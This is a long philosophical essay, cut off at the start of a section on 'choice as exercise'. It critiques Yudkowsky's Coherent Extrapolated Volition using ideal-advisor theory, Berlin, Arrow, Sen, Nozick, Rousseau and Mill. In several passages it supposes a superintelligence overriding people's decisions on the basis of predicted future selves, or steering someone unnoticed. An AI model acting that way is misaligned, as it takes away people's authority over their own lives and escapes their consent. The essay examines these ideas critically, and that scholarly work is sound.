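Yudkowsky does not want a CEV to explain itself. He guesses that a system that argued with people or showed its reasoning would harm them, because they would consult their extrapolated volitions when they should be inventing their own philosophies. He adds that he needs to make his own decisions so that he can "grow up and vote" one day. The fear of dependence is reasonable, but a system that doesn't explain itself gives Fred no chance to agree.

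### What became of the proposal

Yudkowsky wrote in the 2004 version that he might scrap the idea the following year. He meant CEV as a starting point, a system that would determine what kind of system people want and could then replace itself with that. Arbital still describes CEV as the ideal goal for a superintelligence whose builders are extremely confident that they can align it with complicated goals. But it advises against attempting CEV with a first AI, which it says should carry out limited tasks.

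One reason is that an AI pursuing CEV would have an open-ended mission and act without supervision, which is harder to make safe than a bounded job. Another is that phrases such as "know more" are complicated and full of value judgements, so builders might first need an AI that had learned what people mean by them.

Yudkowsky went further in a note he added to the article in 2023, writing that CEV "probably wasn't a good move" for baseline humans (people of ordinary, unenhanced intelligence) to try, even given a long time to deliberate. A flaw in one method of combining people's wishes prompted the note, but his objection applies to the whole project. He doubts that people could build CEV correctly, but he does not say in the note that a correct version would wrong anybody.

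### Ideal advisors

Long before anyone thought of building an improved version of a person, philosophers were using the idea to ask what makes something good for her. Satisfying her desires is not always good for her, since she may reach for a glass of bleach, thinking it is water. Her good may instead be what she would desire if she knew everything relevant. In a post on the forum LessWrong that compares this tradition with CEV, crazy88 and a co-author explain why that answer needs adjusting. Someone who wants to see a film should look up the times, but a fully informed version of her would not want to, because she would already know them. Many philosophers therefore ask what the informed self would advise the ordinary self to do. Connie Rosati, a critic of these views, named them ideal-advisor theories.

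In Peter Railton's 1986 version, a person's good is what she would want her present self to want if she had full and vivid knowledge of herself and her circumstances and reasoned without error. Richard Brandt had proposed in 1979 to test desires by what he called cognitive psychotherapy, in which a person repeatedly and vividly considers the relevant facts to see whether a desire survives. Michael Smith, in *The Moral Problem* (1994), applied a similar idea to reasons for action. On his account, Nadia has reason to do what a fully rational Nadia would want her to do in her actual situation. Smith also thought that fully rational people would come to want the same things for anyone in a given situation, a convergence that Yudkowsky hopes for but does not assume.

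crazy88 and the co-author think CEV has an easier job than these theories. A theory of what a person's good *is* has to give a plausible answer in every case, whereas an AI only needs a decent estimate. This would be a good defence if there were something else for the AI to estimate. Arbital, however, defines what is right, for a given person at a given moment, as the result of extrapolating her mind as it then is. The definition has one clear advantage. A pill that made Nadia approve of murder would not make murder right, any more than a pill that made her see seven apples would add one to the six on the table, because the standard stays tied to her mind before she took the pill. But if the extrapolation defines the answer, then any vagueness in how to extrapolate is vagueness in the answer too.

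### Is there one fully informed viewpoint?

Philosophers have found much vagueness of this kind. Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, recalls an example he used against these theories in 1994. An ideal advisor has to know what every possible first kiss would be like for the person she advises. She could learn about one by having it, but after that she can never again find out what a kiss is like for someone who has never been kissed. Some experiences make it impossible to appreciate others as a newcomer would.

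One could give the advisor amnesia between lives, so that she forgets each life before living the next and gets all her memories back at the end. Sobel objected in 1994 that someone who remembers a thousand lives has a viewpoint unlike that of anyone who lived them. She remembers the contentment of a village priest, but as someone who has also been a racing driver. The process might also drive her insane. Or she might look down on her ordinary self, as most people would look down on their own future after a severe brain injury, and advise that self to die.

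Sobel also pointed out that a person's outlook changes over time. An improved Nadia at thirty and an improved Nadia at fifty may give conflicting advice, and there is no obvious reason to prefer one over the other.

In 1995, Rosati connected the difficulty with character. What a life is like depends on the temperament and concerns of the person living it, and nobody can have every temperament at once. David Velleman had raised a related problem for Brandt in 1988. The same facts can be presented accurately in many ways, and different presentations can produce different desires. Nadia might learn about the floods at the river flat from a table of insurance claims or from photographs of ruined books. Both are accurate, but she might take the flat after seeing the table and refuse it after seeing the photographs. Requiring vividness does not determine which facts to make vivid, or how vivid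 to make them.

crazy88 and the co-author offer a way round some of this, based on an idea of the philosopher Nick Bostrom's. The AI would simulate many versions of Nadia, starting from different times and developing along different paths, and let a parliament of them vote and bargain. No single member has to remember every life, so nobody needs amnesia, and voting gives the AI a way to deal with conflicting advice. The two authors concede that each member may misjudge lives she has not led, and that if most possible paths lead to madness, a random selection of members would produce "a vote by the mad". Whoever decides which Nadias get a seat also has a large say in the result.

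The parliament does not resolve the worry about advisors who look down on ordinary life. A reader of Arbital suggested giving the improved self only the knowledge and skills that the actual person could have gained with enough time and resources. Such an advisor would see the actual person as uninformed rather than hopeless.

These objections get stronger as the extrapolation becomes more ambitious. A version of Nadia who had spent a week in each flat could advise her very well. That version could no longer see the flats for the first time, but nobody needs to do that to choose a flat. A version who could advise her on whether to marry, emigrate or become a parent would need far more experience, and that experience would change her far more.

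### Why improve a desire at all?

David Enoch asks a more basic question in "Why Idealize?" (2005), which Sobel summarises and answers. If a person's desires are the source of what is good for her, as these theories hold, why are her actual desires not enough? People clean a watch and check its battery because there is a correct time, which the watch may fail to show. If the watch's reading *made* it that time, nobody would have this reason to repair it. Similarly, improving Nadia's desires makes sense if there is an independent truth about her good for them to track, but these theories deny that there is such a truth. Enoch allows that someone who openly sets out to revise ordinary thinking about value may escape the objection.

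Sobel replies with the example of an ice cream tasting. To find out which flavour someone likes best, a careful tester has her clean her palate between spoonfuls and varies the order of the flavours. He has no view about which one she should like, and only wants her to react to the flavour itself rather than to the toothpaste she used that morning. Sobel thinks informed desires deserve special weight for the same reason. A desire based on a false picture is, in a sense, not for the thing as it really is. Nadia's preference for the hill flat is a preference for a quiet flat on a hill, which is not among her options.

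This seems right, and it makes good sense of the clause "knew more", but it gives much less support to the rest of CEV. Cleaning the palate leaves a person's tastes as they were, whereas an AI that removed Fred's hatred before consulting him would have changed what he wants. Tasting ice cream also doesn't require immense intelligence. Sobel says that an idealisation loses this justification if it cannot guarantee an accurate forecast of what the options would be like. He also notes that some well-known versions require much less than full information. Bernard Williams required only that the person have no false beliefs, and David Lewis only that she imagine the options accurately.

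Sobel is also discussing what is good for a person, which is a separate question from who may bring it about. Someone can fully accept Railton's theory and still hold that an ideal advisor should only advise.

### Different improvements, different selves

In *On the limits of idealized values*, Carlsmith (2021) finds these theories attractive but has come to doubt that improved selves can have the authority people want from them. He lists eight people whose present attitudes seem mistaken. For example, Alfred dotes on a puppy that is really an unconscious robot. Denny is about to spend $10,000 on a grand piano, but would give the money to a malaria charity if he vividly imagined the lives it would save. Harriet wants a colleague to fail and suffer, but wishes she didn't.

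Carlsmith considers Alfred's case more or less the only one of the eight that is simply a mistake about how to get what one already wants. In most of the others, the improvement favors one side of a conflict within the person. For example, Denny would choose differently if he vividly imagined the dying children, but he might change his mind again if he then vividly imagined forty years of playing Schubert.

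Carlsmith contrasts people with an imaginary robot whose goal, making paperclips, is written in one place in its code. An engineer can make the robot smarter and then check that the goal has not changed. A person's beliefs, values and habits are tangled together, so there is no separate record of their values to check. When a procedure gives Nadia different values, nobody can use such a record to settle whether it has improved her or replaced her.

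Carlsmith also considers what "full information" would require. A mind that held it all would need to be vastly larger than a human one, so he imagines "galaxy Joe", a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy. Galaxy Joe's ideal world consists of patterns of light ricocheting among tiny mirror-like machines. He thinks this world is probably not conscious, and he cannot explain its appeal beyond an analogy with abstract jazz. When the ordinary Carlsmith considers creating a world of happy puppies playing in the grass instead, galaxy Joe gravely tells him that this would be a ridiculously severe mistake. Carlsmith would agree if he went through the same process, but he cannot tell whether the process leads to insight or to something like a paperclip maximiser with a human past.

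Galaxy Joe is clearly a long-distance extrapolation, so Yudkowsky's rule would give little weight to his request for mirrors. But he has phrased his complaint about the puppies as a warning, and Yudkowsky wanted distant selves to have a strong power to warn. A rule that forbids more readily than it commands protects people better from an alien self's projects than from its dislikes.

Carlsmith's less exotic example raises the same doubt. He imagines a novel that contains no falsehoods or errors of logic and regularly turns altruists into egoists. An altruist learns that it would convert her as well. Whether her volition is selfish or generous then depends on whether her improved self has read the book. She would call the effect brainwashing before reading it and seeing clearly afterwards. One possible test for brainwashing, whether the persuasion would have worked regardless of its content,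 faces two objections. People become attached to whichever town they grew up in, and few regard that as brainwashing, while some dangerous ideas may work precisely because of their content.

Spread measures uncertainty about where a chosen procedure leads, so it does not capture this problem. Two procedures might each have a perfectly predictable result, one producing an altruist and the other an egoist, and an AI could report almost no spread for either procedure.

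Yudkowsky's partial answer is that the extrapolation has to begin from a person's current standards, use them to find slightly better ones, and repeat, climbing "from the foothills of your current self". This rules out procedures that start by rewiring the person. It does not guarantee a single end point, since an early step in one direction may lead to standards that approve of going further that way. He accepts that there may be several stable end points, and this does not much trouble him as long as life is good at whichever one people reach.

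Carlsmith draws a different lesson. If a person has many hypothetical selves, someone has to decide which of them to heed and how much, and in the end that decision belongs to the actual person. She may consult them all, but they have only the authority she gives them. When an AI does the extrapolating, its designers make that decision unless they find a way to leave it to her. Their choice is a further normative assumption, beyond those they needed to infer what she wants. The existence of many such selves also weakens the concession at the start of the refusal, because there is no single choice for a machine to predict if different kinds of reflection would lead Nadia to different choices.

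### Berlin and the "real self"

Isaiah Berlin described the political danger in *Two Concepts of Liberty*, a 1958 Oxford lecture. He started from the harmless idea that a free person is her own master. This idea, he argued, tends to lead people to divide the person in two, with a rational "real" self that ought to rule her passing desires. Someone else can then claim to know what the real self wants. Rulers who reason like this feel entitled to ignore people's actual wishes, and to bully or torture them on behalf of real selves that supposedly agree. Berlin observed that people also tend to identify the real self with something larger than the individual, such as a nation, a church or a class. He called it a "monstrous impersonation" to equate what a man would choose if he were something he is not with what he actually chooses.

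Berlin's complaint was more specific than that phrase, which, read strictly, would make it wrong for the friend to say that Fred wants box B. He accepted that coercing someone for his own good may occasionally benefit him, but he rejected the further claim that the person's real self has consented, so this is not coercion at all.

The friend who tells Fred about box B and opens both lids is guessing what a better-informed Fred would want in order to help the actual Fred choose, and Fred can check the guess by looking. Berlin's warning is about extrapolations used to overrule a person, so it does not apply here. It would apply if the friend forced box B on a protesting Fred, and most strongly if the friend called this obeying Fred's wishes. Advice can still cause trouble. "Your wiser self would leave him" is hard to argue with when it comes from a system that is nearly always right, and a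 person might give in without being forced, though she could still ask why and say no.

Berlin's objection applies partly to CEV. Yudkowsky denies that CEV has moral authority and reserves the right to disagree with it, which no believer in a real self would do. But he also counts it as an advantage that the system would act on people's own volitions, so humanity would never turn its destiny over to an external god. Yet he says that a person's present decision may be overridden if her future self would predictably "shriek in horror" at it. The AI would then be overriding her on the basis of its estimate of a person who does not exist yet and may never exist. Berlin objected to calling this kind of thing self-government. Yudkowsky could drop that description and keep the proposal, but he would have to defend it as paternalism, the overriding of people's decisions for their own good.

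### From boxes to vows

Suppose Teresa, who is twenty-four, is about to enter a convent. An AI predicts that if she spent the next ten years reading philosophy and the history of religion, she would lose her faith and be relieved that she had never taken vows. It also predicts that if she enters the convent now, she will be devout and grateful at thirty-four. Both predictions are reliable.

Fred wants a diamond, so he will judge his box by whether it holds one. When he opens the lid, he learns what is inside, but his standard stays the same. Teresa's two later selves would judge by different standards, which they acquired along the way, and each would think the other had made a sad mistake. Asking which of them is better informed does not help, because one knows the arguments and the other knows what ten years of prayer are like. Sobel's problem about first kisses suggests that nobody can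 know both in the way that each of them does.

A defender of extrapolation can reply that religion is more like the boxes than this suggests, because Teresa wants to serve God, and whether God exists is a question of fact. If a superintelligence knew that there was no God, the Teresa who "knew more" would know it too. This is a fair point, and Yudkowsky considers a similar case. He imagines al-Qaeda programmers who build a CEV believing it will bring everyone to Islam, and he would rather they did not look at the result early and discover that everyone ends up an atheist.

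If Teresa's vow depends entirely on a false belief, she is in Fred's position, except that she can't open a box to check and must take the AI's word. Most vows probably depend on more than that. She may want the silence, the company of the other sisters and the work among the poor, or want to become the kind of person who lives that way, and no fact about God settles how much those things should matter to her.

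*Objections to Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, an online forum post, gives an example that depends less on factual error. A forager wants to kill many animals and become chief. With a different upbringing, the same man might have been a vegetarian mathematician who cared only about understanding reality. The post concludes that he has no set of values he "really" wants, because what he wants depends on his circumstances. A reader replied that the improved self has to say what the earlier self should want, rather than what the improved self wants for himself, just as people recommend films they don't want to see again.

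That reply works for films because both selves agree about what makes an evening enjoyable. It works less well for the forager, because he and the mathematician have different standards. If the mathematician advises by his own standards, he will tell the forager to give up hunting. If he uses the forager's standards instead, he can only give the advice of a well-informed hunter, such as where to find deer.

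Yudkowsky wanted a CEV to leave options open where the future depends on decisions people have not yet made. Teresa's choice seems to be one of these, even though the AI can predict where each path leads. If she takes her vows, she will gradually become someone who is glad she took them, and if she goes to the library, she will become someone else. If the AI chose for her based on what one of these future selves would want, it would already have decided which of them she would become.

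## Combining everyone's wants into one collective volition

Whether Teresa takes her vows is mostly her own decision. But a superintelligence acting for humanity would also face questions that nobody can settle alone, such as how warm the planet should be, and it could not give each person a separate answer to those. Even if it had extrapolated the volition of everyone alive without error, it would still have to combine more than eight billion volitions into one answer.

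CEV starts combining people before it has finished extrapolating them, because one of its improvements is to imagine that people "had grown up farther together". Yudkowsky wants the AI to model how people would influence one another, rather than who Nadia would become if she made all her decisions alone in a padded cell. He wants this partly because people influence one another in real life and partly because he thinks social life helps make them nicer. The extrapolated Nadia has therefore spent years talking to extrapolated versions of her sister, her landlord and many strangers, and some of the agreement the AI finds will have formed in conversations that no actual person took part in.

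### Counting agreement

Yudkowsky calls strong agreement among extrapolated volitions *coherence*. Coherence rises when more people actively want something, and when they want it more strongly or from a more settled philosophy. It falls when others actively oppose the same thing, though less if their opposition is muddled. He calls whatever the AI does because of that agreement *influence*. In his example, a strong, unmuddled preference among 10 per cent of humanity might defeat a minor, muddled preference among 60 per cent.

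He gives no formula, so these weights are only illustrative. Suppose the AI could replace winter with permanent spring. Of every hundred people, 60 would quite like this, 10 would hate it, and 30 wouldn't care. Each supporter's preference has a strength of 1, halved because supporters also say they would miss the snow. Each opponent's preference has a strength of 4. Support comes to 60 × 1 × 0.5 = 30 and opposition to 10 × 4 = 40, so the AI keeps winter, although a simple vote would have favored spring by 60 to 10.

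Opponents also benefit from a rule that coherence should be easier to counter than to create. The AI would need more agreement to steer people than to prevent something, so it could stop someone else from abolishing winter with less support than it would need to abolish winter itself. Where people's wants diverge, it should leave the options open. In Arbital's example, nearly everyone would want the AI to save them from a machine that turns people into paperclips, but they would still disagree about pizza toppings. The AI should therefore stop the machine and let people choose their own toppings.

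Leaving options open works for pizza because each person can choose a different pizza. It is less neutral for winter, because if the AI does nothing, the people who like snow get their way.

The strengths in the example also have to be on a common scale. Nadia's coffee orders revealed only the product of how much she cared and how carefully she chose, and the same is true of anyone's choices. If the opponents' real strength is 2 and not 4, their total falls to 20 and spring wins. Looking inside brains might help, but someone would still have to say what makes two people's wants equally strong. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) points out that the usual justifications for adding up preferences assume that a utility function can represent each person's preferences and that the numbers are comparable between people. The first assumption may fail even for one person, since some pairs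 of options are too different for her to rank.

An AI could avoid the common scale by using only people's rankings. But in 1950 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that, with three or more options, no rule can turn every possible set of individual rankings into a group ranking and also meet four conditions. If everyone prefers one option to another, the group must too. The group's ranking of two options must depend only on how people rank those two. If the group ranks A at least as high as B and B at least as high as C, it must rank A at least as high as C. And no single person's strict preferences may always prevail.

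Mishra (2023), in *AI Alignment and Social Choice*, applied the theorem to how companies train chatbots using people's comparisons of the chatbots' answers. The paper concludes that no voting rule is uniquely democratic and recommends that developers publish the one they use. *Aligned with Whom?* (2022), by Korinek and Balwit, proposes the more modest goal of an AI that respects society's preferences only where it can clearly establish them. Their example is basic human rights, on which the countries that adopted the Universal Declaration agree. This resembles coherence in CEV, except that governments actually adopted the declaration, while CEV relies on a prediction that people would agree.

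### Would extrapolated people agree?

Yudkowsky expects agreement for several reasons. He thinks many disputes rest on factual mistakes or poor solutions to a problem, which more knowledge and thought would remove. He also thinks that hatreds tend to cancel out. Catholics and Protestants in Belfast hate each other, so their wishes pull in opposite directions, while Gandhi and Martin Luther King love everyone, so their wishes add up. But hatreds cancel only when they are mutual. Two hostile peoples may both despise a third, in which case their hatred of it adds up.

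If the AI found little agreement at first, he would let it extrapolate people somewhat further and try a different order of steps. If that failed, the AI should conclude that humankind doesn't want anything in the relevant sense, and stop. He keeps this search small because an AI free to try hundreds of definitions of "want" would probably find one under which people agreed, and that agreement would result more from the search than from what people want.

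Arbital suggests settling the remaining conflicts by bargaining in a version of Bostrom's parliament, with delegates for different people instead of different versions of Nadia. Each delegate has limited influence and can use it on what matters most to the person they represent. A vegan minority could protect animals this way, because few other people would care strongly about being able to hurt them.

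The outcome of any bargain depends on what happens if the talks fail. In Bostrom's original version, a random delegate would become dictator. Thomas Cederborg noticed that this gives bargaining power to people who sincerely want everyone else to suffer. Suppose they make up 1 per cent of the delegates, and that for the others the best possible future is worth 1 and the hell these people would create is worth −100. If the talks fail, the others have a 99 per cent chance of at most 1 and a 1 per cent chance of −100. That averages at most −0.01, which is slightly worse than nothing. They would do better to give the 1 per cent every resource in the universe in return for a promise not to torture them.

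This flaw prompted Yudkowsky's 2023 note on Arbital, in which he wrote that anyone who cannot reliably see the problem, possibly including himself, is not smart enough to implement CEV. The flaw comes from one starting point for bargaining, not from bargaining in general. If each person's life and body stayed safe whenever talks failed, the threat would disappear. But that starting point gives everyone a right before the bargaining begins, and CEV was supposed to discover rights of that kind.

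### How long the rules would last

Yudkowsky removed the ten snow lovers' advantage from the required starting procedure, along with the rest of his rules about coherence and influence. Another reason he gave was that if every change requires broad agreement, so does any change to that requirement, and the people who benefit from it can block its removal. He would accept a world where people compromise over rules, but not one where they compromise over the rules for making rules. He decided that a sufficiently good outcome might require the power to rewrite the whole procedure.

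Constitutions commonly make some rules hard to change so that a majority cannot abolish a minority's protections as soon as they become inconvenient. Yudkowsky wanted to avoid making rules hard to change. Under his revised plan, a large enough extrapolated majority could repeal the rule that let 10 per cent defeat 60 per cent. He guesses that the majority would instead adopt a bill of rights, perhaps one that binds all its successors. He won't write one himself because he thinks he would get at least three out of ten rights wrong.

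### Why not start with individuals?

The AI could instead work out each person's volition separately and act on it only within that person's own life. Yudkowsky thinks this would be a reasonable final arrangement but a bad starting point, because he sees it as irreversible. People could use a collective procedure to give everyone a separate sphere, but if they started with separate spheres, they would have no procedure for redrawing the boundaries, and any mistake the programmers made about those boundaries would be permanent.

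The programmers would also have to define what counts as an individual correctly on the first attempt. Under the collective procedure, they would start with the humans alive today, and the majority could decide later whether to admit chimpanzees. Infants are a harder case. Yudkowsky argues that a six-month-old has no plan to grow up, because that plan comes from its genes and its parents. An AI that extrapolated only what was in the infant's mind might produce an immensely capable infant and leave its parents bereft. He has similar doubts about people with brain damage or Alzheimer's disease, who might not want what others would call rescue.

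Some people, such as infants, need others to decide for them, but it doesn't follow that a majority should hold that power over Nadia. The law lets parents decide for a baby without letting neighbours decide for an adult. The one-way hatch is a better argument, but it helps a minority only if the majority opens the hatch. People who like having power over others' private lives have the least reason to open it, and Yudkowsky admits that 80 per cent of extrapolated humanity might vote to disenfranchise the other 20 per cent.

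Yudkowsky accepts that he might himself belong to the 5 per cent whose considered philosophy is pure libertarianism, and might have thrown away his one chance to free humanity. His answer is "the hell with it", since that would be better than being dead. Christian Rovner, who questioned him about the proposal, found this uncomfortable. Yudkowsky asked Rovner whether he wanted a small minority's idea of an inalienable right to have power over him. Rovner replied that the minority wanted it to have power only over themselves. Yudkowsky said that would be an individual procedure, and choosing it would impose libertarianism on humankind. He also conceded that if libertarianism is correct, he is wrong to design a system that allows coercion.

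Rovner seems to have the stronger argument. Letting the majority choose Nadia's flat takes away her power over herself, whereas stopping the majority from choosing it takes away their power over someone else. Calling both impositions obscures this difference. Yudkowsky could still object that the programmers would decide where Nadia's sphere ends, and he doesn't trust them to decide that permanently.

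A collective procedure must specify whose wants count. The proposal on Arbital would include every living person, even small children and uncontacted tribes, and would leave out animals and the dead unless the extrapolated majority chose to add them. This is partly meant to avoid a fight over who controls the AI. A reader objected that people could just as well argue for weighting by present influence, or for counting everyone who has ever lived. The reader added that equal weights would sharply reduce the influence of nearly every researcher, investor and regulator involved. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* goes further and calls impartially benevolent AI politically infeasible, because building it would conflict with the incentives of every developer with a realistic chance of success.

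To guard against a cruel majority, Arbital suggests that the AI also extrapolate what the project's contributors would want, and use that to accept or reject humanity's result without amending it. After a rejection, the AI would try again, leaving out any part of a person's extrapolated will that would ignore other people once it had power. A second rejection would shut the system down. This does provide a safeguard, but it gives the contributors a veto that nobody else has.

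### Refusing to be extrapolated

Suppose Nadia does not want to be included. She objects to a machine modelling her mind and to the model voting on her behalf.

Yudkowsky's proposal has a way for humanity to refuse, but not for Nadia to refuse alone. If people's extrapolated volitions were against acting on extrapolated volitions, the AI would replace itself with something else or shut down. He thinks it would do the right thing even if people turned out not to want "a mere machine without an immortal soul" to predict them. But the AI would learn of these objections by predicting the people who made them. It would also use its model of a person to work out which of her desires she wants it to count.

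The AI could leave Nadia out of the calculation. She would then have no influence over a world she still had to live in, which is one of Arbital's reasons for including people who cannot speak up for themselves. People who abstain from an election are in much the same position, since the winner governs them too, but they know that nobody has filled in a ballot for them.

Arbital's safeguard makes the problem worse. If an extrapolated person worries about the contributors' check, the AI is to delete that concern and extrapolate her as though she had never had it. This is meant to keep the prospect of a check from distorting the result that the contributors are checking, but the concern it deletes is an objection to how the system treats her.

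The AI might not need to model Nadia in detail. Yudkowsky imagines it concluding with 99 per cent confidence that 78 to 82 per cent of people would agree with some proposition. That would protect Nadia's privacy, but neither her opinion nor her refusal would affect the result. Yudkowsky says he would like his own choices to play some part, for "a sense of meaning and participation", but guesses that CEV could work without this.

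A more respectful arrangement would let everyone else use the system without interfering with Nadia or anything that is hers. Somebody would have to decide what is hers, and the AI would have to put her wishes about those things ahead of other people's. Economists have known for more than fifty years that such a rule can conflict with the principle of doing what everybody prefers, which looks even safer.

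### Two readers and one book

If Nadia wants pink walls and her neighbours want her to have white ones, most people think she should have pink. Sen (1970), in *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal*, examined whether a society could guarantee people such personal choices and also respect unanimous preferences. "Paretian", after the economist Vilfredo Pareto, refers to the requirement that if everyone prefers one outcome to another, society should not choose the second.

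Sen's example has two men, Prude and Lewd, and one copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*, a novel once notorious for its sex scenes. Prude would prefer that nobody read it, but would rather read it himself than let Lewd enjoy it. Lewd would enjoy reading it, but would enjoy the thought of Prude having to read it even more.

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prude | Nobody reads it | Prude reads it | Lewd reads it |
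| Lewd | Prude reads it | Lewd reads it | Nobody reads it |

Now compare the outcomes in pairs.

1. Whether Prude reads the book or nobody does is Prude's business, and he prefers nobody. So "nobody" beats "Prude".
2. Whether Lewd reads it or nobody does is Lewd's business, and he prefers to read it. So "Lewd" beats "nobody".
3. Both men prefer that Prude should read it rather than Lewd. So "Prude" beats "Lewd".

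The comparisons form a cycle. If the AI leaves the book unread, it violates Lewd's say over his own reading, and if it gives the book to Prude, it violates Prude's. If it gives the book to Lewd, it chooses an outcome that both men like less than Prude reading it.

Sen proved that this can happen to any rule that accepts every possible set of preferences, gives at least two people a say over some private matter, and respects unanimity. As Mishra notes, the proof needs neither Arrow's consistency condition nor his condition about comparing two options at a time. But only some sets of preferences produce a conflict, so Mishra goes too far in inferring that an AI trained on many people's feedback will be misaligned with every user in some respect. If Prude and Lewd each cared only about his own reading, Lewd would read the book and neither would mind.

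A defender of CEV may hope that extrapolation would remove the meddling preferences that cause the problem, and Lewd might well become ashamed of wanting to embarrass Prude. But Prude may sincerely believe the book will harm Lewd, and people who care about their friends often keep such concerns when they think harder. Yudkowsky would not want to remove every wish to affect others without their consent, because he thinks this would also remove much of human nature.

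### Waiving a right, or putting it first

In 1974 the philosopher Allan Gibbard replied to Sen that people can waive their rights. If Prude insists on not reading the book, Lewd will exercise his own right and read it, which Prude likes least of all. Prude therefore does better to waive his right and read the book himself. Both men prefer this to Lewd's reading it, which breaks the circle.

Gibbard's waiver follows from the two men's preferences, so an AI that knew those preferences could work out that Prude would be better off without his right and hand him the novel without asking him. A right that an AI can cancel by making this calculation gives no protection against that AI. Prude might instead make an actual agreement, offering to read the book if Lewd leaves it alone. An AI could suggest the deal and carry messages between them, but it would have to accept the outcome if either man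 refused. Lewd may prefer having the book to a promise he can't verify, and Prude may not want anyone checking that he reads every page.

Robert Nozick, in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), denied that rights belong in the ranking. In the passage that the economist Mezzetti quotes, he writes that rights "set the constraints within which a social choice is to be made". People first exercise their rights, which settles some features of the world, and society then ranks the remaining options, "if there are any choices left to make!" Once Prude has declined the book and Lewd has read it, no options remain to rank.

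This respects both men's rights but leaves them with an outcome they both like less than Prude reading the book. Nozick's reply settles the conflict in favour of rights, but it doesn't show that there was no conflict. An AI built on it would leave some unanimous preferences unsatisfied unless the people concerned made a deal. The AI would also need a list of everyone's rights before it started, which Yudkowsky refuses to write. His caution is understandable, but the parliament's trouble with threats suggests that even a procedure for discovering rights needs to start with a few of them.

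Later economists built on Nozick's remark, and several of them, according to Suzumura, described rights in terms of game theory, the mathematics of interacting choices. Roughly, a right is then a set of moves that a person may make, rather than the power to put one outcome above another. This fits what the refusal is meant to protect. Nadia's right to choose a flat is her freedom to sign or not sign, and she can have it even if she ends up with a flat she likes less.

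Other repairs limit the right. In *Negative Externalities and Sen's Liberalism Theorem*, Saari and Petron (2006) consider letting a person decide only when the choice does not have a strong negative effect on others. This is sensible for loud music, but if strong disapproval counts as such an effect, Lewd's freedom to read shrinks as Prude's disgust grows. Defining freedom in the republican way, as not being subject to someone else's power to interfere, does not help either. In *The impossibility of a Paretian republican?*, List (2004) shows that the philosopher Philip Pettit's account of such freedom leads to a version of the same paradox.

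It may be better to require unanimity on general rules than on each outcome. Prude and Lewd might both accept a rule that everyone chooses his own reading, although each would like an exception for this book. Similarly, in Yudkowsky's sketch of a pleasant future, the collective volition would choose a small set of background rules that people could learn and understand, rather than optimise every detail of their lives. Such a system would not decide who reads the novel. But he counted this restriction among the extras that humanity might choose later, so it would not bind the AI that the programmers switch on.

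### Rousseau and the general will

Any justification of CEV as self-government must explain in what sense its result is humanity's own will. Jean-Jacques Rousseau gave the best-known account of how a people can have one will in *The Social Contract* (1762). He distinguished the *will of all*, which is the sum of what individuals want for themselves, from the *general will*, which aims at the common interest. If every household in a town wants to avoid paying for drains, the will of all is against drains, but the general will is presumably for them because everyone shares an interest in avoiding cholera.

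Like the general will, CEV sets aside people's immediate decisions and looks for what they have in common. Rousseau describes particular wills as pluses and minuses that cancel out and leave the general will, much as Yudkowsky expects hatreds to cancel. But CEV is closer to the will of all in that it starts from whatever individuals would want on reflection, including selfish wishes, and doesn't require them to ask what is good for everyone. If improved people remained selfish, CEV would combine their selfish wishes.

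Rousseau's account and CEV also differ on how a common will forms. Rousseau thought well-informed citizens were most likely to find it if they did not confer before voting, because he feared they would form factions and vote as blocs. In CEV, the extrapolated people confer for years. A bigger difference is that Rousseau's citizens actually vote. He held that a people can transfer its power but not its will, so nobody, not even an elected representative, can will on its behalf. He thought the English were free only while they were electing members of parliament.

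Rousseau also described a helper much like a superintelligence. He wrote that finding the best laws for a nation would take a superior intelligence that saw all human passions and felt none of them. His *lawgiver* comes as close to this as a man can. But the lawgiver only drafts the laws and has no right to enact them, because that right belongs to the people, who cannot give it up even if they want to. Even a wise lawgiver's proposal becomes their will only when they vote for it freely.

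Humanity's extrapolated agreement may be an excellent prediction of what people would will together, but they have not yet willed it. Suppose a clerk who can predict jury verdicts almost perfectly says, correctly, on the first morning of a trial that all twelve jurors would vote to acquit after three days of argument. The jury still has not reached a verdict, because no juror has listened to the evidence, changed her mind in response to another juror, or taken responsibility for the result.

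Rousseau's support for the refusal is awkward, however, because he thought that outvoted citizens had been mistaken about the general will, and that society could force them "to be free" by making them obey it. That is close to the reasoning Berlin feared. Yudkowsky is more liberal on this point, since he would feel no duty to agree with a CEV. Taking part in a vote may help to make its result the people's own, but that does not settle what voters may decide about Nadia.

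Yudkowsky partly accepts the difference between predicting and willing. He says that CEV's solution only has to be good enough across a range of possibilities, so it may not match what any actual, matured humanity would vote for as best. He intends CEV to give way to direct voting once people are wise enough that their decisions no longer conflict with their volitions. Until then, people's readiness to vote would be judged against the AI's own model of those volitions.

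## Personal sovereignty against a better judge

Deciding where Nadia should work doesn't require combining different people's volitions. She makes the choice and mostly lives with the results, so the refusal's second claim, that knowing someone's wants better gives no authority over her, should be easiest to defend here. Its defenders give different reasons. Some think each person knows her own interests best. Others think people partly make their wants by deciding, so an observer has nothing to find beforehand. Still others think some decisions belong to a person however badly she makes them. Each reason needs to hold even when the AI is, by stipulation, the better judge.

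### Who knows best

In *On Liberty* (1859), the English philosopher John Stuart Mill argued that society may restrain an adult only to prevent harm to others. Over his own body and mind, Mill wrote, "the individual is sovereign". One of his reasons was that a person usually cares more about his own well-being than anyone else does, and knows his own feelings and circumstances far better. Outsiders have to rely on general presumptions, which may be false, or true of most people but not of him. Mill wrote that the strongest argument against the public interfering with purely personal conduct is that, when it does, "the odds are that it interferes wrongly, and in the wrong place".

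The argument fails completely against a superintelligence. The AI has a detailed model of Nadia, so it doesn't need general presumptions about women of her age. If its designers built it to serve her interests, it will not neglect them as a distant public might. Like the refusal from error, the argument then starts to favour the machine. In *Paternalism*, the philosopher Gerald Dworkin points out that a utilitarian argument of this kind can establish only a presumption against interference. The difficulty is older than AI. In *Legal Paternalism*, Joel Feinberg (1971) compared parents who tell a child that "daddy knows best" with a state that often knows its citizens' interests better than they do.

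Mill also warns that if others try to force people of independent character to be prudent, they will rebel, and may do the exact opposite to show their spirit. He thought the coarse manners of Charles II's time were a reaction of this kind to Puritan strictness. A superintelligence could predict such a rebellion, which would give it a reason not to use visible force. But the risk of rebellion would give it no reason to avoid steering Nadia in ways she never noticed, which many people would find worse.

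### Choice as exercise

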